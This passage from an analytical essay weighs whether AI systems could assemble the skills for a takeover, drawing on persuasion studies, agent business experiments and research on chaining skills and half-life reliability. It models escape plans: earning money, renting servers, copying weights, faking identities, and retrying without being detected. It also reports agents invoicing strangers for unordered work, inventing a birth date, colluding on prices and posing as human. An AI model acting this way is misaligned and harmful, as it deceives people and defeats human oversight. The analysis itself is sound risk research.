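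Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. When participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, the researchers detected no effect of them on how much participants gave.

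### Recruiting someone for months

An AI system attempting a takeover might need a person to sign a lease, carry a hard drive out of a building or ignore an alarm. Persuading someone to do these things is very different from changing a stranger's opinion of a policy. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, were paid and risked at most a pound. If an AI system asked someone to help with something they opposed, they could lose their job or go to prison for helping, and would have good reason to ask a friend for advice.

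Recruitment also has a different standard of success from mass persuasion. An average shift of 13 points across a large population can decide a vote, even if many people's views don't change at all. A recruiter needs a particular person to act at a particular time, and a failed approach may end in a call to the police. Hackenburg's averages are of little help in estimating how often that would happen.

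The AI's main advantage, supplying many facts, may also count for less here. This works well on someone who has never thought much about a policy, but an employee who refuses to disable an alarm probably already knows enough about alarms. To recruit that employee, the AI would have to find out what they want, keep a story consistent over months and notice when trust is slipping. Nobody has tested this in a controlled experiment, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so ethically. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that existing experiments do not track how often models use manipulative tactics or how those tactics relate to changes in belief.

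Some of the evidence favors the AI system, however. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 percent of the participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group. The AI's advantage was larger among people who started out less favorable, although this may be partly because their views had more room to shift. An AI system recruiting people could also talk to them every day. The researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question, so the decay in persuasion they found after a single conversation may not apply.

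An AI system might not need to convert anyone, because it could hire people for jobs that look ordinary. Luna, an AI agent that Andon Labs has put in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, hired two full-time workers, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At a café, another agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications and interviewed candidates by phone. Such hiring combines persuasion and procurement, and it avoids the difficulty of asking people to do something they oppose, as long as each job looks harmless. It also takes money and usually a legal employer, which for Luna's workers is Andon Labs.

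### Raising money

The longest-running experiment in AI fundraising is the AI Village, an AI Digest project in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, work together in public. In spring 2025, four agents spent two hours a day for a month raising money for two health charities. According to their final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, they collected $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine supporters for the Malaria Consortium. The total of $1,984 was 28 percent of their goal.

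The agents set up the donation pages, ran a Twitter account and posted appeals, with some help from visitors to the project's website, who could write to them in a shared chat. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, questions how much the agents' work contributed. One of their forum posts still had no upvotes when the experiment ended, and some donors may have given out of pity. The 26 gifts averaged about $76, so a few curious followers of the project could account for much of the total.

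A year later, newer models tried again, this time for Doctors Without Borders. *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, by an agent with the account name gemini-3-1-pro, reported $320 from 12 donors. *AI Village Turns 1*, by claude.opus.46.model, later gave the count on the campaign page as $505 toward a goal of $5,000. For weeks the agents had believed that they had already beaten the previous year's result, because they had mistaken the $232 total on one donation page for that year's full total. A staff member corrected them, according to the summary in AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*.

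One of the models in the 2026 campaign was Claude Opus 4.6, which also raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers for Save the Children in an experiment. The researchers in that experiment brought it 1,528 people, one at a time, each with a bonus they could donate. In the AI Village, the agents had to find the donors themselves. The amounts raised in the two settings are not comparable. Fundraising requires getting people to listen, in addition to the subskill of persuading them once they are listening.

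AI models trying to earn money by selling things have also struggled to reach customers. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how the start-up Bottleneck Labs gave the model a working phone app, some cash and 24 hours. The model improved the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, but brought in no new revenue.

The company then gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the models sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that one model paid itself. Grok 4.5 offered résumé rewrites to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a public hiring thread, and one job seeker started a new thread to complain. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit software projects. When email providers limited its messages, it began sending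 invoices through a payment company that would email the recipients for it. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. The staff stopped the run and voided the invoices after complaints arrived.

Qwen's change of method is a small example of integration, because when one channel closed, the agent found another that would carry the same message. Sending invoices for unordered work was also a bad choice, since it makes people angry and leaves a written record. The agent had considered whether uninvited invoices were too aggressive and decided they were legitimate. An AI system that made similar choices during a takeover would probably attract attention early.

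The most recent test had stricter rules and stronger models. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses of their own design. Each business had $1,000 and a bank account, and was not allowed to send unsolicited messages. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all 15 lost money over that time. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and took in about $698, but spent too much on advertising. Of its five businesses, a printing service for funeral programs had both the highest revenue and the largest loss, $503. Astra made no sales but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent so little.

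Few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours, so these losses are weak evidence of what the models could do in a year. But the sales show that current models can find a product that strangers will pay for. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people.

None of these experiments involved investment. A person who gives $76 to a charity can afford to lose it and will probably never check what happened to it, but an investor who puts in a million dollars will want to know who owns the company, meet its directors and read its accounts, and can sue if the answers turn out to be false. Success with small donors therefore doesn't show that an AI system could raise the sums that a takeover might need. The system could try to steal the money instead, and current models are stronger at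 hacking. The difficulty would then be procuring accounts that could receive stolen money without a bank freezing them.

### Buying from people who may cheat

Procurement means finding suppliers, agreeing on prices, paying and making sure the goods arrive. Anthropic and Andon Labs have tested it since 2025 by letting AI agents run small shops. In the first phase of Project Vend, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

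Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius a web browser, software for tracking customers and orders, and access to the cost of each item. The business then made a profit in most weeks and expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer.

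Anthropic's staff looked at what had gone wrong and wrote better instructions for Claudius. The new models came from Anthropic's general training, not from training specifically for shopkeeping. Claudius's losses led to improvements only because people studied them, and an AI system working in secret would not have that help. It could keep notes and rewrite its own instructions, but it would first have to recognize its mistakes.

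A second AI agent, placed above Claudius as chief executive, was much less useful. It cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Having copies of an AI system check each other's work does not help much with errors that all the copies make.

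Claudius remained easy to fool. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Someone else persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the models to be helpful, which leads them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

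Training itself may have made AI agents too agreeable, because raters prefer agreeable replies. This differs from the uncorrected flaws that the Bobby Fischer example suggests. But companies that use AI agents for purchasing lose money when the agents are too agreeable, so developers have a reason to fix the problem.

Purchasing agents seem to have made progress. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* tried to trick Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. One of them forged a letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff and told the agent to treat a request as official. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo rejected the letter and also refused to buy firearms. A single afternoon of attempts by journalists isn't a systematic test, but Claudius had fallen for much weaker tricks.

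Simulations allow more careful comparisons. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location. It spends a simulated year finding suppliers on the internet, negotiating by email, restocking the machine and setting prices. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after a deal. Even honest ones may bargain hard, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices by negotiating persistently or changing suppliers.

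*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a related test that adds competitors. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Both tests matter for the rehearsal objection because they require an AI to combine skills while others react, and they end in a checkable reward. A developer could therefore use simulations like these for training as well as testing. Skeptics who hold that no training could resemble a contest with several opponents have to explain what a simulated market leaves out. Their best answer is that the opponents in these simulations are trying to make money, not to work out whether the buyer is an AI system that should be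 shut down.

### Keeping records and proving identity

Vendo had more trouble with its own records than with forged letters. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that the agent works very well on a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

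A false note of this kind is a failed hand-off that nobody notices, so the next step starts as if the goods were on their way. In the earlier example of an AI system renting servers for itself, a note that wrongly recorded the servers as paid for might go unnoticed until the system tried to copy its weights to them. In ordinary business, customers complain when an order is late, but an AI system acting in secret would have fewer people to point out its mistakes.

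Luna, the agent running Andon Market, had a similar lapse. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the staff policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. In September 2026, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was losing money. An AI-run café in Stockholm has done better, judging by the title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Petersson thinks AI systems now run vending machines about as well as people could, but do worse as a business involves more workers, contractors and regulators. He has a commercial interest in the claim about vending machines, but not obviously in the claim that AI does worse at more complex businesses.

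The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tested the steps of autonomous replication with 20 families of related tasks. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 families, or in nine counting only the hardest versions. Models could rent servers from cloud companies, but they struggled with the checks that banks and other firms use to confirm a customer's identity. Ten attempts is a generous allowance for such checks, because a bank that has rejected nine applications from the same customer may well refuse to look at a tenth.

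Newer models sometimes leave these tasks unfinished because they refuse a step they may be able to do. In the December 2026 business test, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and asked for human help 21 times. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth in a sign-up form, calling it "a false statement about identity". Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a date of birth and, as Faisal reports, finished tasks that the other two had passed to a human. The first two models may therefore be better at procurement than their results indicate. An AI system trying to take over would presumably lie on a form, so its developers could not treat such refusals as evidence of inability.

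A made-up date of birth can get past a web form, but not past a bank that requires a passport and a live video of the applicant. An AI system might forge both, steal someone's identity, or pay a person to open the account. Paying a person is probably the simplest option, and it shows how one subskill can make up for weakness in another. But that person would then control the money and could tell investigators about the arrangement.

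The shop experiments avoided most of this difficulty. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could not access a payment system and had to check with a human before every purchase. People delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in company offices, reports that the agents made all the business decisions but could pay the company's staff to help with ordering and physical tasks. The agents in the business tests by Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs started with bank accounts.

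## The arithmetic of chaining skills

AI systems do well on separate tests of several subskills, but some of the failures in business experiments happened between skills, as when Vendo recorded purchases it hadn't made. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much such gaps could matter.

### Five steps and four hand-offs

Take the earlier example of an AI system that wants computing power its developers cannot switch off. It has to earn money, set up a company, rent servers, break into the machine that holds its weights, and copy the weights to the servers. These five steps have four hand-offs between them. Suppose that step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, that hand-off j succeeds with probability hⱼ, and that no result changes the chance of any other. The whole plan then succeeds with probability

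P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × h₁ × h₂ × h₃ × h₄

If the system succeeds at each of the five steps 90 percent of the time and the hand-offs never fail, P is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If each of the four hand-offs works only 80 percent of the time, P falls to 0.59 × 0.8⁴, or 0.24. A system that scores 90 percent on every separate test would fail at the whole plan about three times in four.

Part practice, or training on each skill separately, raises the p's, and tests of separate skills measure them, but the h's remain unknown. With the same test scores, P would be 0.57 if each hand-off worked 99 percent of the time and 0.04 if each worked half the time. Perfecting all five skills would only raise P from 0.24 to 0.41, because in this example the hand-offs lower P more than all the skill failures combined.

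### Retries and detection

An agent can usually try again after a failure. Suppose it can try each step and each hand-off up to three times, and that the tries are independent. The probability that all three tries fail is 0.1³, or 0.001, for a step and 0.2³, or 0.008, for a hand-off. The whole plan now succeeds with probability 0.999⁵ × 0.992⁴, or 0.96, although no skill has improved. This supports the decomposition reply, because mediocre hand-offs do little harm if the agent can keep trying.

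Retries also make test results look better. RepliBench allowed ten attempts at a task, so a model with an independent 7 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass slightly more often than not.

In a takeover, however, somebody may notice a failure. Let the system retry as often as it likes, but let each failure have a probability q of being noticed and ending the attempt. If s is the chance that a step eventually succeeds, then

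s = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)s

The first term covers success on the first try. The second covers a failure that nobody notices, after which the system is back where it started. Solving for s gives

s = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If every failure carries an even chance of exposure (q = 0.5), each step succeeds with probability 0.95 and each hand-off with probability 0.89, so the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.48. Unlimited retries at that risk therefore help much less than three safe ones.

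The system's ability to recover from a failure matters at least as much here as how often it fails. Cutting the failure rate of each of the five skills from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise P from 0.48 to 0.61. Halving q instead would raise it to 0.68.

The chance of detection also varies from step to step. Perhaps nobody will ever look at a failed login on a neglected server, but a bank keeps a record of a rejected application, and an employee who refuses a bribe will remember the offer. An AI system could probably retry technical steps many more times than steps that involve people. The chance can also change between tries at the same step. A bank may become more suspicious after each failure, while the system may learn something that improves its next try. The formula also leaves out successes that someone discovers later, such as a break-in that an administrator finds the next morning.

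Running many copies of the system raises the plan's chance of success only if catching one copy doesn't stop the others. Suppose ten copies try the plan one after another, each with a 0.48 chance of success. If catching a copy stops only that copy, at least one of the ten will almost certainly succeed. If catching any copy stops them all, the chance remains 0.48, because the first copy either succeeds or is caught. The outcome could therefore depend heavily on whether banks, cloud companies and police forces tell each other what they notice.

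### When failures are not independent

An AI system that fails at a task once tends to fail at it again, and may well do so for the same reason. Fithian found that in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the system either always succeeded or always failed. A model that treated the runs as independent predicted about 60 percent.

Retries can be much less useful when failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Three independent tries at even odds would produce at least one success 88 percent of the time, but GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If it was incapable of those tasks, retries could not have raised its success rate above about two-thirds.

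Suppose that in the worked example, a server company always accepts the same 80 percent of applicants and always rejects the other 20 percent, and that every other step and hand-off works the same way. Three tries are then no better than one, so P stays at 0.24 instead of rising to 0.96.

Dependence between steps can help the system. For instance, a company with a convincing history might find it easier both to open a bank account and to rent servers. Given the nine separate probabilities, P could be as high as 0.8, the weakest hand-off's chance of success, if the successes coincide as much as possible, or as low as 0 if at least one step fails in every attempt. Only trials of the whole sequence could narrow this range.

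If a step keeps failing, a system can also substitute another. If it cannot register a company, it could pay someone who already has one. Two independent routes that each work 80 percent of the time give a 96 percent chance that at least one works. But a new route adds new hand-offs. For example, servers rented in that person's name may have to be paid for from that person's account. The system also has to recognize when to abandon the first route, a part of integration that the model treats as effortless.

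### Ord's half-life model

Most real tasks are not divided into a known number of steps, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. He proposed that an AI agent has roughly the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Statisticians call this rate of failure the hazard.

With a constant hazard, success declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

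S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50 percent time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

The chain model gives the same curve if a task consists of many small, equally difficult steps and failing any one of them fails the whole task. But Ord used results on complete tasks, so the half-life already reflects failures at the hand-offs within those tasks, which tests of separate skills miss.

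The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported was 27 hours. An agent with a half-life of that length would succeed 90 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about four hours. It would complete a 160-hour task, a month of full-time work for a person, about 1.6 percent of the time. If a takeover takes at least that much skilled work and allows only one attempt, these figures seem to support the skeptic.

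It may not last, because horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length of task that agents complete half the time would reach 160 hours, roughly a working month, about 9 months after November 2026, and 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, after about 22 months. To complete the month-long task 90 percent of the time, an agent would need a half-life of about 1,050 hours, which the same trend would reach after about 19 months.

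The measurement error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, would move each of these dates by a little over four months. The gap between benchmarks and office work matters more. Closing the gap that Naam found at OpenAI and Google would take more than five doublings, or about a year and a half at the same pace. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI had been growing since June, so the delay could be longer. Fithian notes that difficulty may rise with length at a different rate on tasks longer than any yet tested.

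### Whether the hazard is constant

The evidence since Ord's paper does not settle whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. The models were therefore less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model implies.

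In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. By these estimates, people with the same 50 percent horizon as an AI agent would do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord had already suspected that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

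The choice of curve makes an enormous difference far from the 50 percent point. All three curves below have a horizon of 27 hours:

| Curve | 90 percent success up to | 99 percent success up to | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.1 hours | 23 minutes | 1.6 percent |
| Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | 1.2 hours | 1.4 minutes | 13 percent |
| METR's curve, with β = 1 | 3 hours | 16 minutes | 14 percent |

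For a plan that allows only one try at each step, the 99 percent column matters most, and there a falling hazard looks very bad for the AI system. If the system can attempt the whole plan many times without being caught, the last column matters more, and there a falling hazard looks much better for the system than a constant one. Ord calls the 99 percent horizons deeply uncertain. METR does not report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

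The hazard may also appear to fall only because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Suppose an agent has a constant 50 percent chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a constant 10 percent chance in each hour of an easy one. In an equal mix, 30 percent of attempts fail in the first hour. The remaining attempts are mostly on easy tasks, so only 24 percent of them fail in the second hour, and 19 percent of those still left fail in the third.

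In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's curves cannot rule out this explanation and uses repeated runs to look for a better answer. Two runs of a one-hour task contain as many minutes of risk as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard is constant within tasks and the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths, an agent should succeed in both short runs as often as in one long run. The pair should do worse if the hazard falls during a task, because it includes two risky beginnings, and better if the hazard rises.

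Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's older data, the results for each of the five strongest models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising hazard depended on where the human task times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, that evidence was no longer clear for any of the ten strongest models.

Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Errors might build up as an agent works, or a task that takes a person twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an AI system. Zhao argues that telling these explanations apart would require testing the same task at several lengths.

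*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) takes roughly this approach, using generated tasks of varying length and 10,664 recorded runs. A constant chance of failure per step best fit the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success stayed high until some critical length and then dropped sharply. The paper compared a constant failure rate, a straight-line decline and a sudden drop, so it did not directly test Ord's newer curve. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model, which suggests that no single half-life would describe an agent across all the parts of a takeover.

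### Repairing errors

The half-life model's simplest explanation is that any failed step ruins the task. If so, small improvements in reliability are very valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that an agent which gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself has a 50 percent horizon of

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99 percent accuracy per step, this is about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it is about 693. A benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, while the length of chain that the agent could manage grew tenfold.

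Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each. Each turn, the model had to look up another word's number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but when it answered without reasoning first, it made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

The researchers then planted wrong answers in the models' earlier turns. Models that answered directly, including larger ones, made more new mistakes when they could see more old ones. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Today's leading models also reason before they answer, so the build-up of errors in 2025's direct-answer models is weak evidence about them.

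The experiment gave the models the complete plan, so it tested whether they could carry out a long sequence of steps, not whether they could choose one. Ignoring an old mistake also doesn't repair its effects. If an AI system's bank application fails, for example, the failure stays on record even if the system reasons clearly afterward.

### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

Failed tries in METR's tasks have no lasting consequences, so q in the detection formula is close to zero for these tasks. The horizon already includes the benefit of retrying. Applying the formula to a 27-hour horizon as if each task allowed only one try would count the retries twice.

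The same agent would presumably have a shorter horizon if some of its failures ended the attempt. Evaluators could measure the difference by running the same long tasks with and without an alarm that stops the run after certain mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network would be a good place to start.

Clear feedback also makes errors easier to repair. When METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they noticed that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. The models still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information they hadn't been given. A programmer can use an error message to locate a mistake, but a bank may begin an investigation without telling its target.

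## Experiments on whether models combine separately learned skills

A 27-hour time horizon shows that a model can combine skills, but not how it learned to. Leading models have trained on so much text and so many tasks that an outsider can rarely tell whether a particular combination was new to them. Researchers avoid this problem in controlled experiments by training a model on the parts of a task, withholding some or all of the combinations, and then testing the model on those combinations. They call success on such a test compositional generalization.

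The decomposition reply would be strongest if a model could pass after practicing only the parts. It could also hold if a model needs practice at combining skills but can get it from combinations other than the one it will eventually use, such as those in ordinary work.

### Networks that could jump but not jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, ran the best-known early test on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models. Their task, SCAN, is a toy language with 13 words and 20,910 commands, each of which translates into a sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" means jumping three times, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, repeated four times. Anyone who understands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice".

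When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best one translated 99.8 percent of the rest correctly. Training on a random 4 percent was enough for about 93 percent accuracy. But random selection leaves few real gaps in the training data, because nearly every fragment of a test command also appears there.

In the next experiment, the networks saw "jump" only by itself, about 10,000 times, along with every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network correctly translated 1.2 percent of the commands that combined "jump" with something else. It had learned its training commands almost perfectly, so a lack of practice at the parts cannot explain the failure.

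The networks did much better with "turn left". They were also trained on that command only by itself, yet the best one translated 90.3 percent of its combinations. The likely reason is that the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", also include a left turn, so the networks had practiced using the action in context. The "jump" failure was also fairly easy to repair. Adding 8 different combinations of "jump" to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3 percent, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4 percent.

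The networks also did poorly on longer sequences. After training on every command that needed up to 22 actions, the best network correctly answered 20.8 percent of those that needed 24 or more. Giving it the correct length of each answer raised this to 60.2 percent, so some of its errors came from ending its answers at the wrong point.

Lake and Baroni had suggested training a network on many small learning problems with similar rules, in the hope that it would learn what the problems had in common. Six years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a network on a constantly changing stream of tasks that required it to combine parts, and found that it could become about as systematic as people. This undercuts the idea that neural networks are inherently unsuited to combining parts. It does not show that practicing the parts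 is enough, because the network was trained to combine them.

### Long multiplication and inherited errors

Transformers had similar trouble with problems that take many steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied three such problems: multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two adjacent numbers. They trained GPT-3 on small versions, including about 1.8 million multiplications, and withheld the larger ones.

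GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Adding worked steps to the training examples did not fix this, and neither did a $50,000 training run that continued long after accuracy on the small problems had leveled off. The failure on larger problems was therefore not due to a lack of practice at small ones, at least for this model and this kind of training.

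The worked steps also showed that models usually carried out a single step correctly given its inputs, but those inputs were often already wrong. In one set of larger multiplications, 82.3 percent of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. GPT-3 seems to have recognized some of these answers instead of calculating them.

Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that such failures are hard to avoid. Let ε be the chance that a correct calculation goes wrong at any given step, and let c be the highest chance that a calculation which has gone wrong gets back on track. On a very long chain, the chance of being right at the end cannot exceed

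c / (c + ε)

They expected c to be tiny, since a model that has gone wrong would need luck to reach the right result. If ε is 1 percent and c is 0.1 percent, the limit is about 9 percent. But if the model rechecks its work and has a 9 percent chance per step of repairing an earlier mistake, the limit rises to 90 percent. The argument is therefore much weaker for a model that can find its own errors.

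The leading models of 2026 reason at length before they answer, which gives them a chance to do so. Developers also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models, whereas GPT-3 learned these tasks by imitating correct examples. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on tasks that chain several operations. Models trained by imitation did well on problems of the sizes they had trained on but much worse on larger ones, much as in *Faith and Fate*. Performance on larger problems fell less with reinforcement learning.

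### Learning to combine from examples

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether small models could learn to combine skills by training on texts written by a stronger model. The models had to write a few sentences on a given topic, using several named language skills at once, such as metaphor and a particular kind of logical inference. GPT-4 wrote 13,957 training texts, each displaying one, two or three skills.

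The researchers included no training texts that displayed four or five skills, and they used only literary and rhetorical skills in the texts that displayed two or three. The models saw skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, only one at a time. The table gives the percentage of tests on combinations of these other skills in which Mistral-7B, a small open model, got full marks. For each test, the researchers counted the best of three attempts.

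| Skills to combine | Before training | After training on single skills | After training on one to three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 48 | 64 | 86 |
| Three | 8 | 20 | 49 |
| Four | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Five | 1 | 4 | 13 |

The middle column shows that training on single skills helped somewhat, but much less than training on combinations. This suggests that the model didn't improve only because it knew each skill better. The evidence is even clearer for a second model, Llama-2-13B. On the literary and rhetorical skills, training on single skills raised its score for one skill from 52 to 87 percent, but its score for combining two fell from 17 to 15 percent. GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favored writing like its own. The researchers therefore had Claude 3 Opus regrade some of the work, and it found the same pattern.

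Mistral-7B had learned something about combining skills that applied beyond the skills it practiced on. But the test does not require one skill to build on the result of another. A writer can put a metaphor in one sentence and an inference in the next, and a poor metaphor does not make the inference fail.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested skills that do depend on one another. They taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 25 ways of altering a string of letters, and gave each one a meaningless name so that the model could not guess what it did. For example, removing the vowels from "banana" gives "bnn", and then collapsing repeated letters gives "bn". The opposite order gives "bnn", because "banana" has no repeated letters next to each other until the vowels are gone.

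Once the model knew all 25 functions, the researchers ran several versions of reinforcement learning on it. They trained on one group of functions and tested on combinations from another, so the model could not succeed by memorizing particular pairs. Training on single functions brought accuracy to about 90 percent on single functions, but it stayed below 25 percent on pairs and close to zero on combinations of three or more. Training on pairs raised accuracy on combinations of three from 5 to about 30 percent, and on combinations of four from 1 to 15 percent, although the model had never practiced combining more than two.

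When the researchers trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it never got above 2.6 percent on three-function problems, so seeing pairs was not enough by itself. Without reinforcement learning on pairs, more than half of the failures on these problems came from ignoring the combination, for instance by working out one function and stopping. Those failures disappeared after reinforcement learning on pairs, and the most common error was then getting a single function wrong.

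The most useful result for the decomposition reply is that skill at combining carried over to a different task, but only when the model already had that task's basic skills. The task was Countdown, in which a player has to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Yuan and colleagues taught the model the basic skills of Countdown, then gave it reinforcement learning only on strings. Its accuracy on three-number problems was 17 percent without the string training, about 20 percent after training on single string functions, and 35 percent after training that included pairs of functions. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

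A defender of the decomposition reply needs roughly this to happen on a far larger scale. An AI system would learn to combine skills in ordinary work and then apply that ability to a combination nobody had trained it on. But the improvement shrank quickly as the problems got harder. With four numbers, the best version solved only about 6 percent of the problems.

How well models combine skills also depends on how the parts fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and found that they could handle more numbers than in training and unfamiliar shapes of expression. The models learned evenly balanced expressions first and stayed weak on those like 50 − (20 ÷ (3 + 2)), where everything to the right of the first number must be calculated before that number can be used.

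### When training on the parts fails

Several studies have found that reinforcement learning on separate skills does little to help models combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 percent on individual mathematical skills after such training, but almost always failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. Yuan and colleagues reply that the training never rewarded combining skills. Their own single-function experiment supports this explanation, but it also supports the skeptic's point about practicing skills separately, since rewarding individual skills was not enough to teach models to combine them.

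He et al. made the most direct comparison. They gave small models tasks with data structures, ways of organizing information in a computer. A simple task might be to insert a 4 at a certain place in a list, and a composed task might be to make several insertions and deletions in a row and give the final list. They trained one version of each model only on single operations and another only on sequences, for the same number of training steps.

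Training on single operations usually made the model better at single operations but little or no better at sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest on tasks that required merging separate lines of work. On these tasks, the model trained on single operations performed the individual operations almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the full task fell to almost zero as the problems grew. Similarly, in a small trial with software tools, practice on requests that needed one tool call did not prepare a model well for requests that needed several.

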